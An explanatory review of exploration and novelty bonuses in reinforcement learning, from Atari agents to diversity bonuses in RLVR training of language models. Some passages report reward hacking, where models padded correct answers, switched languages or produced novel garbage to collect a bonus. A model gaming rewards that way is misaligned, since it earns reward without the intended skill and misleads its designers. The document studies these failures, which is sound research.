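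The smallest example is a row of five states. The agent starts in state 5 and earns 1 for moving from state 2 to state 1, which ends the run. Suppose γ is 0.9 and each update completely replaces the old estimate. The first run raises the value of state 2 from 0 to 1, so the explorer earns 1 (ignoring p). The second run raises state 3 to 0.9, the third raises state 4 to 0.81, and the fourth raises state 5 to 0.73. After that, the task policy has nothing left to learn in this example, and the bonus is gone.

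The explorer earns nothing for watching a TV that brings no task reward, because the TV never changes the task values. The weakness is that before the first task reward, all the rises in those values are zero, so only the penalty p guides the explorer. The penalty makes untried actions look better than tried ones, but an agent with the penalty alone explores in the same way.

In a maze with exits worth 1, 1, 2 and 5, agents with this bonus learned better policies than agents that acted at random, took the least-tried action or had only the penalty. The agents with the bonus stayed "obsessively" in areas where the values were still improving. The results are averaged over 30 runs, but the maze was small enough for the values to fit in a table.

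### Never Give Up and Agent57

*Never Give Up* (Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues, 2020) trained 32 policies at once, using a single network that takes the policy's number as an extra input. The bonus weight rises from 0 for the first policy to 0.3 for the last, while the discount factor falls from 0.997 to 0.99. The team needed the first policy, which ignores the bonus, because the bonus never fades completely.

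In *Pong*, an agent with one policy, trained at a bonus weight of 0.3, scored −9.4. The full agent, which has 32 policies, scored 19.6 using the policy trained at a weight of zero, close to the 20.9 that the same learner achieved without any bonus. In *Pitfall!*, where exploring and scoring require much the same behaviour, the single policy did about as well as the full agent.

Never Give Up gives less support than it seems to for training a task policy on an exploring policy's data, because each policy trains only on its own episodes. When half of each training batch came from the other policies, the average score on hard exploration games fell slightly. The policies seem to benefit from each other mainly through shared network weights.

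Sharing network weights between the policies also has drawbacks. In *Breakout*, the task policy, which gives the bonus zero weight, scored 533, compared with 838 for the learner without a bonus. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the most exploratory policy outscored the task policy. Scoring above 16,000 requires reaching the second level, which means passing up immediate rewards, and the task policy failed to learn to do this from task reward alone.

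Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) addressed two of these problems in *Agent57*. First, they gave the task reward and the bonus separate networks. They tested this in a room of 15 × 15 squares, empty except for a coin that ends the episode when the agent takes it. The task policy should go straight to the coin, while an exploratory policy should avoid it and visit every other square. With a single network, the task policy did worse as the bonus weight increased, but separate networks let it cope with a much wider range of weights.

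Agent57's second change was to stop giving all 32 policies equal playing time. Before each episode, a bandit algorithm picks the policy with the highest average task score, after adding an allowance for policies it has tried less. It considers only the last 160 episodes, because the policies keep changing. Half the time during training, it picks at random instead.

A similar bandit uses task scores to choose the policy for the final evaluation, so that policy may still include a bonus, but only where the bonus seems to help. In *H.E.R.O.* the bandit tended to choose a high bonus weight throughout training. In *James Bond* it started with exploratory policies and moved to more task-focused ones.

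Agent57 was the first learning agent to beat the standard human score in all 57 games of the usual Atari benchmark. It needed 5 billion frames for the first 51 games and 78 billion frames, about 41 years of play at 60 frames per second, for the last one, *Skiing*. Not all of this success came from the bonus. A version with no bonus, whose bandit chose only between discount factors, beat the human score in 54 games and had a higher median score than Agent57.

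Agent57 learned slowly. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reports that in *Alien*, Agent57 averaged about 3,100 points after 1 billion frames and 253,000 after 90 billion. MEME, a more efficient successor, averaged 84,000 after 1 billion.

### Go-Explore: return first, then explore

Go-Explore separates returning to a promising place from exploring beyond it. It attributes the failures of earlier methods to two problems, detachment and derailment. Detachment cut the agent off from the unexplored part of the west maze in the earlier example. Derailment happens when the agent's own exploration stops it from getting back to a promising place.

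Derailment becomes more likely quickly as distance increases. If a promising ledge is 100 precise moves away and the agent takes a random action 5% of the time, it completes the route without a random action in only 0.6% of attempts.

The first phase of *Go-Explore* repeats four steps:

1. Choose a state from an archive of states the agent has reached.
2. Return to it without exploring, for example by reloading a saved state of the game.
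3. Explore from there.
4. Add any interestingly different states to the archive, along with the way to reach them.

The paper compares this to lighting up a house room by room, starting from the rooms next to those already lit. An archive entry stays available no matter how often the agent has visited it, which solves detachment. The agent also returns to an entry without exploring on the way, which solves derailment.

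This phase produces recorded routes that may fail if the game behaves slightly differently. A second phase therefore trains a policy to imitate the best routes under random variation. This is the task policy, and it starts learning only after the search has found good routes.

The main limitation is step 2, because a robot in a kitchen can't reload a saved state the way an emulator can. The designer also has to decide which states count as different. If the archive compared raw images, a noisy TV would fill it with static.

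### Exploring before the task is known

In reward-free exploration, the agent explores before anyone specifies a task. It gathers experience using only a bonus and learns a model of the world from that experience. When the designer later supplies a task reward, the agent uses the model to plan a policy for that reward.

According to the review *Intrinsic Motivation in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a model trained on mixed rewards becomes biased towards one goal, which is a reason to leave the task reward out of the first stage. The review's examples, Plan2Explore and MAX, both use ensemble disagreement as the bonus.

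*Explicit Explore-Exploit Algorithms in Continuous State Spaces* (Henaff, 2019) extends E3's guarantee to problems with infinitely many states. Its algorithm keeps a set of models that fit the data so far and looks for policies on which the models' predictions disagree most. Running each of these policies produces data that rules out some of the models. The algorithm then uses the remaining models or the collected data to find a near-optimal policy for the task. The number of samples it needs depends on a measure of the problem's complexity, not on the number of states. The proof assumes that the set of models includes a correct one and that the planner always finds the best plan.

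The data collected by the exploring policy can be used for many tasks, so this approach is attractive when a designer expects to train several policies in the same environment. It can be wasteful for a single task. If a building has 1,000 rooms and the task involves only ten, an explorer trained without task reward may spend most of its time in the other rooms, because nothing in its reward favors those ten.

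### Two direct tests of separation

*Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration* (Schäfer, Christianos and colleagues) compares training one policy with training two in small environments. With two policies, the explorer learns from the task reward plus the bonus, and the task policy learns from the task reward alone.

The experiments used two kinds of environment, DeepSea and Hallway. DeepSea is a square grid where the agent moves down one row per step and reaches the goal only if it goes right every time. A random player reaches it about once in 1,000 episodes on a 10 × 10 grid and once in a billion on a 30 × 30 grid. In Hallway, the goal is some way along a corridor that may continue beyond it. The agent earns 1 for reaching the goal and another 1 for every ten steps it stays there, so a bonus for leaving the goal conflicts with the task.

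The table shows average task return with a count bonus. The one-policy agent uses a standard algorithm, A2C. The first task policy also uses A2C, while the second uses a form of Q-learning called DQN. The averages cover all of training, so they reflect both how fast an agent learned and how well it performed by the end.

| Environment | One policy | Separate task policy (A2C) | Separate task policy (DQN) |
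|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSea, 14 × 14 | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| DeepSea, 20 × 20 | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| DeepSea, 24 × 24 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.53 |
| DeepSea, 30 × 30 | −0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Hallway, goal at 20, nothing beyond | 0.61 | 0.42 | −0.05 |
| Hallway, goal at 20, 20 cells beyond | 0.55 | 0.70 | −0.12 |
| Hallway, goal at 30, nothing beyond | −0.33 | 0.55 | −0.17 |
| Hallway, goal at 30, 30 cells beyond | −0.06 | 0.22 | −0.10 |

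Training separate policies helped in the longest corridors but often hurt in the intermediate tasks. The choice of bonus also matters. With an ICM bonus, in the corridor that ended at its goal at position 30, a single policy scored 1.16 and a separate A2C policy scored 0.52. Schäfer and colleagues report that separate policies needed up to 40% fewer episodes than the best single-policy agent, but only in some of the harder tasks.

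The evidence that separate policies make training less sensitive to the bonus weight is somewhat better. The team varied the weight from 0.01 to 100. On the 10 × 10 DeepSea grid, separate task policies trained with A2C or DQN came close to the best return at almost every weight, while agents with a single policy were more sensitive, especially to large weights. But in a Hallway task with the goal at cell 10 and 10 more cells beyond it, every method failed at very small and very large weights. Separation gave only a slight advantage there, since a badly chosen weight still produces a policy that explores poorly.

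Whitney, Bloesch and colleagues (2021), in *Decoupled Exploration and Exploitation Policies for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, got clearer results with a different arrangement, called DEEP. The exploration policy learns from the bonus alone, but the agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to the product of the probabilities that the exploration and task policies assign to it.

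Suppose the task policy gives three actions probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the explorer gives them 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Multiplying the two probabilities for each action gives 0.07, 0.06 and 0.06, so the agent takes each action about a third of the time. If the task policy gave the third action a probability of zero, the agent would never take it, however novel it was. The method therefore works best with a task learner that keeps some randomness in its policy.

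The team used four simulated control tasks, such as swinging a ball into a cup and making a two-legged figure walk. They also built a harder version of each, with less varied starting positions and sparse rewards. They ran every method eight times per task:

- In the original tasks, DEEP did as well as the plain learner or slightly better. Adding the bonus to the reward did clear damage in two of the four.
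- In the harder versions, DEEP learned fastest. Adding the bonus to the reward beat the plain learner in two and lost to it in the other two.

These tests don't isolate the effect of separating the policies, because DEEP also updates its explorer much faster than usual, recalculates old bonuses and gives untried actions optimistic value estimates. In a grid world without task reward, faster updating alone made a bonus-driven agent explore more of the grid.

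Whitney and colleagues also built a corridor where DEEP does worse, with a tiny goal close to the start. The plain learner found the goal sooner through small random movements, while DEEP moved quickly past it and came back to it later.

### The cost of learning from another policy's data

The task policy has to learn from the actions of the exploration policy, which behaves differently. This causes three problems.

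**Importance weights.** Suppose that in some state going right earns 1 and going left earns 0. The explorer goes right 10% of the time, while the task policy would go right 90% of the time. The true average for the task policy is 0.9, but the explorer's records average 0.1. Importance weighting corrects this by multiplying each record by

ρ = task policy's probability of the action / explorer's probability of the action

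The weight is 0.9/0.1 = 9 for going right and 0.1/0.9 = 0.11 for going left. The weighted average is 0.1 × 9 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.11 × 0 = 0.9, which is correct, but the estimate from a single batch can be far off. A batch of ten records has a 35% chance of containing no moves to the right, which gives an estimate of 0, and a batch of ten with two moves to the right gives 1.8. The task policy needs 81 times as many records from the explorer as from its own experience to get an equally precise estimate.

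If the learner weights whole sequences, it must multiply the weights of the individual steps. Five steps with a weight of 9 each give the sequence a weight of 59,049. The learner can cap the weights, but a simple cap of 2 in this example would lower the average estimate from 0.9 to 0.2. On the 14 × 14 DeepSea grid, the weights swung widely, and some swings seemed to coincide with drops in the task policy's score. Retrace, a more careful way of capping the weights, gave similar results.

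**Value errors on unfamiliar actions.** Q-learning needs no importance weights, because it updates each estimate towards the reward plus the highest estimate in the next state. However, the highest estimate tends to be too high. If a state has 20 actions, all truly worth 0.5, and the agent's estimates are typically off by 0.1 in either direction, the highest estimate will be about 0.69 on average. Updates then spread this error to earlier states.

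An agent that acts on its own estimates tends to correct such errors, because it tries the overrated action and gets less reward than it estimated. A task policy that never acts in the environment can't do this. Its estimate is corrected only if the exploration policy happens to try the action, and that policy may have stopped visiting that part of the environment once the curiosity bonus there faded. This may be why the DQN task policy failed in every Hallway task, although Schäfer and colleagues suggest only in general terms that a mismatch between the two policies' data caused the failure.

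Both problems get worse as the policies behave more differently. When Schäfer and colleagues removed the task reward from the explorer's training, its behaviour differed more from the task policy's. On the 10 × 10 DeepSea grid, the task policy still learned to reach the goal, even though the explorer never scored well. In the corridor with the goal at cell 20 and another 20 cells beyond it, the task policy did worse.

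They then added a penalty based on the KL divergence between the two policies, which kept them closer and made the scores steadier. The numerical example shows why this helps. When the explorer goes right 10% of the time, the divergence is 1.76 nats. If the penalty raises that 10% to 60%, the divergence falls to 0.23, the largest weight falls from 9 to 1.5, and the task policy needs only 6 times as many records instead of 81. The explorer also explores less, so the penalty's strength is another setting to tune.

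### When to use two policies

Separate policies make the most sense when the bonus never fades, when exploring conflicts with doing the task, or when the final policy has to be free of the bonus for some other reason. *Pong* and the longer Hallway corridors are examples of such cases. Training separate policies also requires enough computing power for both and an algorithm that learns well from data another policy collected.

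One policy is enough if the agent already learns the task without a bonus, or if the bonus fades early and the final policy passes the checks for bias. It may also be the better choice when exploring and doing the task look much the same, as in *Pitfall!*

A compromise that takes less computation is to learn separate values for the task and for exploration and combine them only when choosing an action. Morere and Ramos (2020), in *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL*, pick actions using the task value plus κ times the exploration value. The designer can change κ at any time, and setting it to 0 stops the deliberate exploration at once, without retraining. But separate values aren't enough if a single policy still trains on their sum. When Whitney and colleagues tried that, it never beat simply adding the rewards.

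If there are two policies, the task policy should play some of the training episodes itself, so that it can discover its own mistakes. During training, the designer should also compare:

- **The task scores of both policies.** If the explorer scores higher, as in *Montezuma's Revenge*, the task policy isn't picking up what the explorer has found.
- **The return the task policy predicts and the return it gets.** A policy that expects 0.9 and earns 0.3 is probably overrating actions it has hardly seen.
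- **The divergence between the policies and the largest importance weights.** If both rise just before the score drops, the explorer has probably moved too far away.
- **The explorer's useful data.** A task policy can't learn much if nearly all the records come from one corner of the environment or contain no task reward.
- **A single policy with the same total budget.** This includes the steps and computing time for both policies, since a second policy has to justify its cost.

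## Novelty and diversity bonuses in language-model training

Training a language model to reason raises the same exploration problem as *Montezuma's Revenge*, and researchers have tried many of the same bonuses. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model answers a question, such as a maths problem, and a program checks the answer, usually giving a task reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each token (a word or part of a word) that the model writes is an action, and the whole answer is an episode. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes this reward as sparse, because the model receives it only for the final answer.

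Most of the studies below use an algorithm called GRPO or a close variant. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same question, often eight, and gives each one an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. If two of the eight answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

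### How RLVR narrows a model's answers

Suppose a model solves a question by a common method half the time and by a rare method 5% of the time. A group of eight attempts contains four common solutions on average and has a 66% chance of containing no rare one. Training on a group without a rare solution makes the common method more likely and everything else, including the rare method, less likely. The next group is even less likely to contain a rare solution.

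*LAD* (Li and Li, 2026) reproduced this with 50 options in place of written answers. The values of the options formed three separate peaks, but GRPO put most of its probability on a single option. With the penalty Li and Li had added, the best policy would have covered all three peaks, so the collapse seems to have come from how the algorithm learns.

Researchers call this narrowing entropy collapse. The entropy of the next token is

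H = −Σ π(t) ln π(t)

where π(t) is the probability that the model writes token t next, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69 nats. If one has a probability of 99% and the other 1%, the entropy is 0.06. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting LLM Exploration via Weak-Model Guidance in RLVR*, explain that entropy tends to drop sharply early in training, which leaves an overconfident model few chances to discover other routes to a right answer.

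Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, reveals the loss. To estimate it, researchers sample n answers, count the c correct ones and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. With one correct answer out of four, pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@2 is 0.5.

Suppose a test has two questions, and a model answers each correctly 10% of the time. Its pass@1 is 10% and its pass@64 is 99.9%. After training, it answers one question correctly 60% of the time and never answers the other correctly. Pass@1 has risen to 30%, but pass@64 has fallen to 50%.

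Real results are less extreme. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model with GRPO and tested it on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems. Training raised pass@1 from 41.3% to 51.8% but lowered pass@128 from 73.8% to 71.6%. Across two models and four benchmarks, the original model overtook the trained one by k = 128 in three of the eight comparisons, so RLVR doesn't always reduce the range of questions a model can solve.

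Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, found the narrowing during training itself. They counted how many training questions a model had solved at least once, and compared this with the number that the original model solved in the same number of attempts. The model in training was ahead at first, but the original model eventually overtook it. This shouldn't happen if training on one question doesn't affect the others, because a question the model has never solved gives it no task reward to learn from. But the model also produced fewer different answers to its unsolved questions, apparently because it had learned to concentrate on one answer to the solved ones.

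### Exploring in training and varying answers in use

A designer may want a bonus to make the model try new things during training, or to make the finished model give varied answers. Song and colleagues point out that a model can do either without the other.

On a question whose right answer is 42, a model that explores well over time might answer 17 every time in one group of eight answers, 23 every time in the next, and 42 every time in the third. It finds the right answer even though no group contains any variety. Another model might give the same eight different wrong answers in every group, so each group is varied but the model tries nothing new after the first.

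Game-playing agents mostly need exploration during training, since the goal is a single good policy. Language model users can often sample many answers and keep the best one, so variety is also useful in the finished model. A bonus that compares an answer with all earlier answers in training encourages exploration over time, while one that compares it with the other answers in its group encourages variety.

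### Token entropy

The simplest bonus rewards the entropy of the model's next-token distribution, so that the model keeps assigning probability to several possible tokens. It takes little extra compute because the model already calculates these probabilities.

But high entropy can come from changes in wording alone. *Rewarding the Rare* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two solutions to x² − 5x + 6 = 0 that both use the quadratic formula and differ only in how many steps they write out, while a third solution uses a different method, factoring. Token entropy doesn't distinguish a difference in wording from a difference in method. *Count Counts* (2025) similarly objects that randomness in single tokens doesn't add up to coherent exploration over a long chain of reasoning. Its method, MERCI, gives a count-based bonus to the whole chain.

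The measured gains are small. In tests by Li and Li on six maths benchmarks, plain GRPO averaged 37.3%, and a version that adds entropy to the advantage averaged 38.1%. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the same version had a pass@16 of 50.9%, below GRPO's 51.3%.

### Rare final answers

Song and colleagues count final answers. Two maths solutions can differ in thousands of ways, but the original models gave fewer than 50 different final answers per question on average, even with many samples. This makes it practical to use the ordinary count bonus of 1/√N, where N is the number of times the model has given that answer to the question during training. To stop the model from collecting the bonus by simply writing an unusual number at the end, the team excluded the final answer's tokens from the update and trained only on the reasoning that led to it.

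This bonus helped the models solve more training questions but didn't consistently improve their test scores. Returning to a room in a maze can reveal something new, but a wrong answer to a maths question stays wrong however often the model repeats it. The model still receives a bonus of 0.5 the fourth time it gives that answer. Song and colleagues suspect that these repeated answers hurt performance on new questions.

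The best version, UCB-Con, subtracts a constant from the bonus. If the constant is 0.5, an answer earns a positive bonus the first three times, nothing the fourth time and a penalty after that. UCB-Con switches the bonus off when every answer in a group is right, because it would otherwise penalise the model for repeating a correct answer. UCB-Con gave the best test scores at every k from 1 to 32 in most settings.

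To encourage variety within a group, the team also tested a penalty called Batch. For each answer in a group of n, it subtracts 1/n for every other answer that is the same. If five of eight answers agree, each of the five loses 0.5. Models with this penalty solved fewer questions during training than models with UCB-Con, but had a better pass@k at large k by the end. On unsolved questions, they gave 5.4 different answers per group of eight, compared with 4.9 for UCB-Con and 4.8 for GRPO.

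A bonus based on counting final answers works only if there are few distinct answers. It doesn't work for proofs, which have no short final answer to compare, and it doesn't distinguish between two methods that lead to the same number.

### Rare solution strategies

Hu and colleagues count methods. A larger language model reads all eight solutions to a question and sorts them into clusters by their overall strategy. The training algorithm then divides each solution's advantage by a power of its cluster's size:

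new advantage = advantage / f^α

Here f is the number of solutions in the cluster and α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the effect. Suppose half the solutions in a group are correct, so each correct one has an advantage of 1. With α = 1, a correct solution that shares its strategy with two others has its advantage reduced to 0.33, while one with a unique strategy keeps its advantage of 1.

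Since the division never changes the sign, a correct answer can't end up with a negative reward for being common. But the formula also applies to wrong answers, so a failed attempt at a unique strategy keeps its full penalty of −1, while three failed attempts that share a strategy get −0.33 each. The method therefore amplifies both reward and penalty for rare strategies relative to common ones, which may be a drawback on questions where a new approach takes several tries to get right.

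The study's main measure is the area under the pass@k curve, which averages pass@k over all values of k up to a limit. On AIME, a US high-school competition, the area with k up to 64 was 0.131 for the original Qwen2.5-7B model, 0.116 after ordinary RLVR and 0.160 with the new method. The gain over ordinary RLVR was much smaller on medical cases, where the new method scored 0.564 and ordinary RLVR 0.560.

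Hu and colleagues also compared solutions with known human methods for 20 AIME problems. In 32 attempts, the trained model found more of these methods than the original model on four problems and the same number on the other 16. Comparing against the original model doesn't separate the effect of the bonus from that of RLVR. The judge also requires extra computation and can misclassify ambiguous solutions.

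### Semantic diversity

DARLING, the method of Li and colleagues, uses a smaller network to decide whether two answers are equivalent. An answer's diversity is the share of the other answers in its group that differ from it, and the reward is

r = quality × diversity

For maths, quality is 1 or 0, so a wrong answer gets no reward however unusual it is. Qwen3-4B trained this way averaged 26.9% at pass@1 and 61.0% at pass@128 over four competition benchmarks, compared with 23.4% and 53.4% with ordinary GRPO. The 14-billion-parameter model's pass@128 rose from 60.0% to 70.2%.

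Multiplying by correctness ensures that no wrong answer outscores a right one, but training can still make some right answers less likely. If a group contains eight correct solutions, six sharing one approach and two each using a different one, the six common solutions have a diversity of 2/7, or 0.29, and the other two have 1. The group average is 0.46, so the common solutions have a negative advantage even though they are right. This spreads the model's probability over more approaches, which is a risk if the common approach is also the most reliable.

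Li and colleagues also tried a much cruder measure, the share of an answer's four-word sequences that appear in no other answer in the group. Average pass@1 fell to 22.5%, below ordinary GRPO. The model had learned to switch to another language or keep writing after the final answer. In one example, it solved a geometry problem, then added notes on which parts were tough, what it had learned and how difficult the question was. The padding earned a bonus because the answer was correct, so checking for correctness doesn't prevent this kind of exploitation.

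The team also trained models on open-ended requests, using another model's scores to measure quality. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a judge compares two models' replies, the win rate rose from 48.7% with GRPO to 55.2% with DARLING. More than half of this gain came from a separate change, no longer dividing the advantage by the standard deviation, because GRPO with only that change reached 52.6%. But the bonus was responsible for the increase in variety, and in maths the separate change made almost no difference.

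### Unfamiliar hidden states

A language model's hidden states are the lists of numbers it computes internally while reading or writing text. Similar texts tend to produce similar lists, so researchers can compare these lists to measure novelty without a judge.

*Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (Tuyls, Foster and colleagues, 2025) introduces RepExp, which averages the last layer's hidden states over a whole answer to get one vector per answer. It then computes a bonus by applying the E3B formula to these vectors, with the group of answers in place of the earlier states in an episode. Because the group includes the answer being scored, the bonus always lies between 0 and 1. During training, RepExp adds the bonus to the task reward with a weight of 0.01.

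In tests with Qwen2.5-7B, RepExp preserved or improved pass@k at large k but slightly reduced it at small k. On AIME 2024, 80 samples from the RepExp model were as likely to include a correct answer as 256 samples from the GRPO model. Each training step took about 1.37 times as long.

The team gave no bonus when every answer in a group was wrong, because giving one there made performance worse. This removes the bonus from the questions where the model most needs to explore. The harm probably arises because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group. When all the task rewards are equal, the only differences in a group come from the bonus, and the division cancels out the bonus's weight of 0.01. Novelty alone then determines what the model learns from that group. The same would happen when every answer is right.

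*Navigate the Unknown* (2025) avoids the problem by adding its bonus only after calculating the advantages from the task reward.

How well a bonus based on hidden states works depends on the model that produces them. In a separate test without training, Tuyls and colleagues used the bonus to pick a varied selection from thousands of answers that had already been generated. This usually helped strong models find a right answer in fewer tries, but it gave no benefit or made results worse for weak ones such as Qwen2.5-0.5B. It also failed when the answers were generated at a high temperature, which makes the model's choice of words more random. The team suspects that incoherent text looks novel in the hidden states, which would be a language model's version of the noisy TV problem.

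*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) standardises the RepExp bonus and adds it with a weight of 0.1 in tasks where a program cannot mark the answers. Without a reliable check on correctness, a designer has less protection against answers that are strange without being good.

### Exploration-Distillation

In October 2026, Punjwani and Goldblum tested the older idea of separate explorer and task policies on language models. Their bonus applies RND to hidden states from three of the model's layers, averaged over the answer.

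When every answer could earn the bonus, training became unstable, because the model could raise its reward by "generating novel garbage". They therefore paid it only for correct answers:

r = correctness + λ × novelty × [1 if correct, 0 if wrong] + length penalty

A correct answer gets +1 and a wrong one gets −1, with a length penalty between 0 and −1 for answers close to the length limit. A correct answer scores at least 0 and a wrong one at most −1 for any bonus weight λ.

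One round of Exploration-Distillation, or ExpDis, has four steps:

1. Train an explorer with this reward for 200 updates.
2. Keep only its correct answers that finish within a set length and contain no repetition loops. For each problem, keep just the shortest, up to 500 answers in all.
3. Train a fresh copy of the original model to imitate these answers. This copy is the task policy, which the paper calls the student.
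4. Train the task policy for 100 more updates with ordinary RLVR and no bonus.

The full version spreads the same 300 updates over several rounds, with several explorers in each. Each round starts from the previous round's task policy, and λ falls from 0.75 to 0.25 over four rounds. The baseline is DAPO, a variant of GRPO. The table gives average pass@1 and pass@64 over five maths benchmarks, in per cent.

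| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Ministral-3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 43.4 / 73.8 | 61.1 / 79.9 | 28.0 / 56.5 |
| DAPO | 45.6 / 74.6 | 62.6 / 81.1 | 29.6 / 60.1 |
| DAPO with the bonus | 45.1 / 74.4 | 62.2 / 80.8 | 29.2 / 59.2 |
| DAPO, four times as many updates | 47.3 / 76.2 | 63.6 / 82.8 | 30.9 / 62.4 |
| ExpDis, one round | 48.9 / 77.8 | 64.7 / 84.5 | 32.2 / 64.6 |
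| ExpDis, several rounds | 51.8 / 83.0 | 66.5 / 87.6 | 34.8 / 72.6 |

On these figures, adding the bonus directly to DAPO lowers accuracy slightly, while using it in a separate explorer helps a lot.

Two rows of the table look interpolated rather than measured, though. For all three models and every k reported from 1 to 64, the score for DAPO with the bonus lies a quarter of the way from the DAPO score to the original model's score, to within about 0.01 points. The score for the longer DAPO run lies exactly halfway between the scores for DAPO and one round of ExpDis. Separate training runs would be very unlikely to line up like this. Until someone explains or reproduces these scores, they are poor evidence that a direct bonus lowers accuracy or that ExpDis beats longer training.

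Punjwani and Goldblum also report that the direct bonus lowered average maths performance in a separate test with bonus weights from 0.25 to 2 and three random seeds. This is evidence that the bonus hurts maths performance, but the size of the loss remains uncertain.

**Damage to other abilities.** Punjwani and Goldblum note that a model could forget most of Wikipedia and still earn a high maths reward, so they tested general knowledge, logic puzzles and instruction following. DAPO with the bonus scored below the original model on these tests, while ExpDis avoided the decline. They call the drops modest and speculate that larger training runs would do more damage.

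**Ablations.** On AIME 2024 with Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO scored 50.1% and ExpDis scored 52.8%. Skipping either the filtering or the final RLVR stage lowered ExpDis's score to 49.8%. With three explorers, keeping every correct answer gave an average of 49.0% over the five benchmarks, about the same as with one explorer. The full filter raised this average to 49.5%. Two other novelty measures, including one adapted from RepExp, also did better than DAPO, at 47.4% and 48.1%.

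All these variants keep the bonus, so a run of the same procedure with an explorer that gets no bonus would be needed to show how much of the gain comes from imitating short, correct answers. The task policy's RLVR stage also used a fifth of DAPO's learning rate, which could by itself help preserve abilities and variety.

The filter also doesn't fully protect the task policy when the weight λ is too high. At λ = 2, the explorer gave 23.6 different final answers per AIME 2024 problem, compared with 8.5 for DAPO, but the task policy trained on the explorer's output gave 7.9, fewer than the original model's 8.9. The best weight was about 0.5, where the explorer gave 12.6 different answers and the task policy gave 9.9.

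The evidence comes from short training runs on maths questions, with models of up to 4 billion parameters. Punjwani and Goldblum expect the method to matter more at larger scale and on tasks such as theorem proving, but they haven't tested this.

### Why the results differ

The other studies report gains from bonuses applied directly to the model's own training, and their designs differ from the direct RND bonus in several ways.

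| Bonus | Compares an answer with | Can a wrong answer earn it? | Models trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare final answers (UCB-Con) | All earlier answers to the question | Yes | 7 and 8 billion parameters |
| Rare strategies | The rest of its group | No | 7 and 8 billion |
| DARLING, in maths | The rest of its group | No | 4 and 14 billion |
| RepExp | The rest of its group | Yes, unless the whole group is wrong | 7 billion |
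| RND added to DAPO | All answers on which the predictor has trained | No | 1.7 to 4 billion |

What a bonus measures probably matters more than whether it rewards only correct answers. The direct RND bonus rewarded only correct answers and reportedly still did harm, while UCB-Con and RepExp can reward wrong answers and did well. Padding an answer can't make its final number or its strategy any rarer, but it can change the wording and the hidden states. The four-word bonus also rewarded only correct answers, but it failed because padding could change what it measured.

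RepExp also uses hidden states but avoided the problem, perhaps because its bonus adds at most 0.01 to a task reward of 0 or 1 in groups that mix right and wrong answers. The direct RND bonus had a weight of 0.5, but the two raw bonuses have different scales, so these numbers aren't directly comparable.

The amount of training also differs greatly. Punjwani and Goldblum used 19,200 answers in a whole run. Tuyls and colleagues used 8,192 answers per batch on most benchmarks, so three batches exceeded that total, though their answers were much shorter. The Qwen3 models in the ExpDis study had also learned from larger models already trained with reinforcement learning, and DAPO improved them by only about two points, so even a small distraction can cancel much of the gain.

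Finally, the studies measure different things. A bonus that makes answers within a group more varied almost directly targets pass@k, so a higher pass@64 is unsurprising. Song and colleagues and Tuyls and colleagues tested their trained models only on maths, so they couldn't have noticed damage in other areas.

A novelty bonus may sometimes help a model keep skills it already has. *Venture* (2026) trained a robot policy, built on a vision-language model, with and without a novelty reward. The reward didn't help on 65 tasks that the policy couldn't do at the start. The policy succeeded in 3 of 1,156 attempts with the reward and 5 of 1,106 without it. But on ten tasks left out of training, where the original policy had succeeded 74% of the time, the policy trained with the reward scored between 68% and 75% at four checkpoints, compared with 59% to 66% without the reward. Each version was trained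 only once, so this is only weak evidence.

### Getting variety without a bonus

A designer can also change the task reward to match how people will use the model. In *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026) train for pass@k directly, on the grounds that bonuses need careful tuning against the task reward. An answer gets credit for how much it improves the best result in a set of k, and a final adjustment then centres the scores.

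For example, in a group of eight answers with k = 4, a single right answer gets a credit of 1, because any three others would all be wrong. If four are right, each gets a credit of 0.11, the chance that three answers drawn from the other seven are all wrong. Training therefore concentrates on questions that the model rarely solves. On five maths benchmarks, the method did better than GRPO and a version with an entropy bonus. The model still learns nothing when the whole group is wrong.

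Shen and colleagues instead have their model continue a partial solution written by a smaller model from another family for a fifth of the training prompts. The unfamiliar opening makes the model less certain of what to write next, so more groups contain both right and wrong answers. The improvement over ordinary RLVR grows as k increases.

Both methods are fairer baselines for a bonus than plain GRPO, because a bonus that can't outperform them adds a setting to tune without improving results.

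### Checking a language model trained with a bonus

The designer should compare the trained model with the original model and with a model that had the same amount of RLVR but no bonus. Pass@1 shows whether the bonus has reduced accuracy. Several training runs are needed, because AIME has only 30 questions a year and one question changes the score by 3.3 points.

The pass@k curve should extend to at least the number of samples that users will draw. Scores at large k can be misleading on AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A model that guessed at random would find the right answer within 64 tries about 6% of the time, and sensible guesses would do better. A bonus for varied answers could therefore raise pass@64 without teaching the model any new mathematics.

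Checking the reasoning helps to rule this out. Punjwani and Goldblum measured faithfulness, meaning whether the reasoning in an answer supports its conclusion. Faithfulness typically fell in explorers trained with the bonus, even though only correct answers earned the bonus. A designer can sample correct answers from each model and have a person or a separate model judge whether the steps lead to the result.

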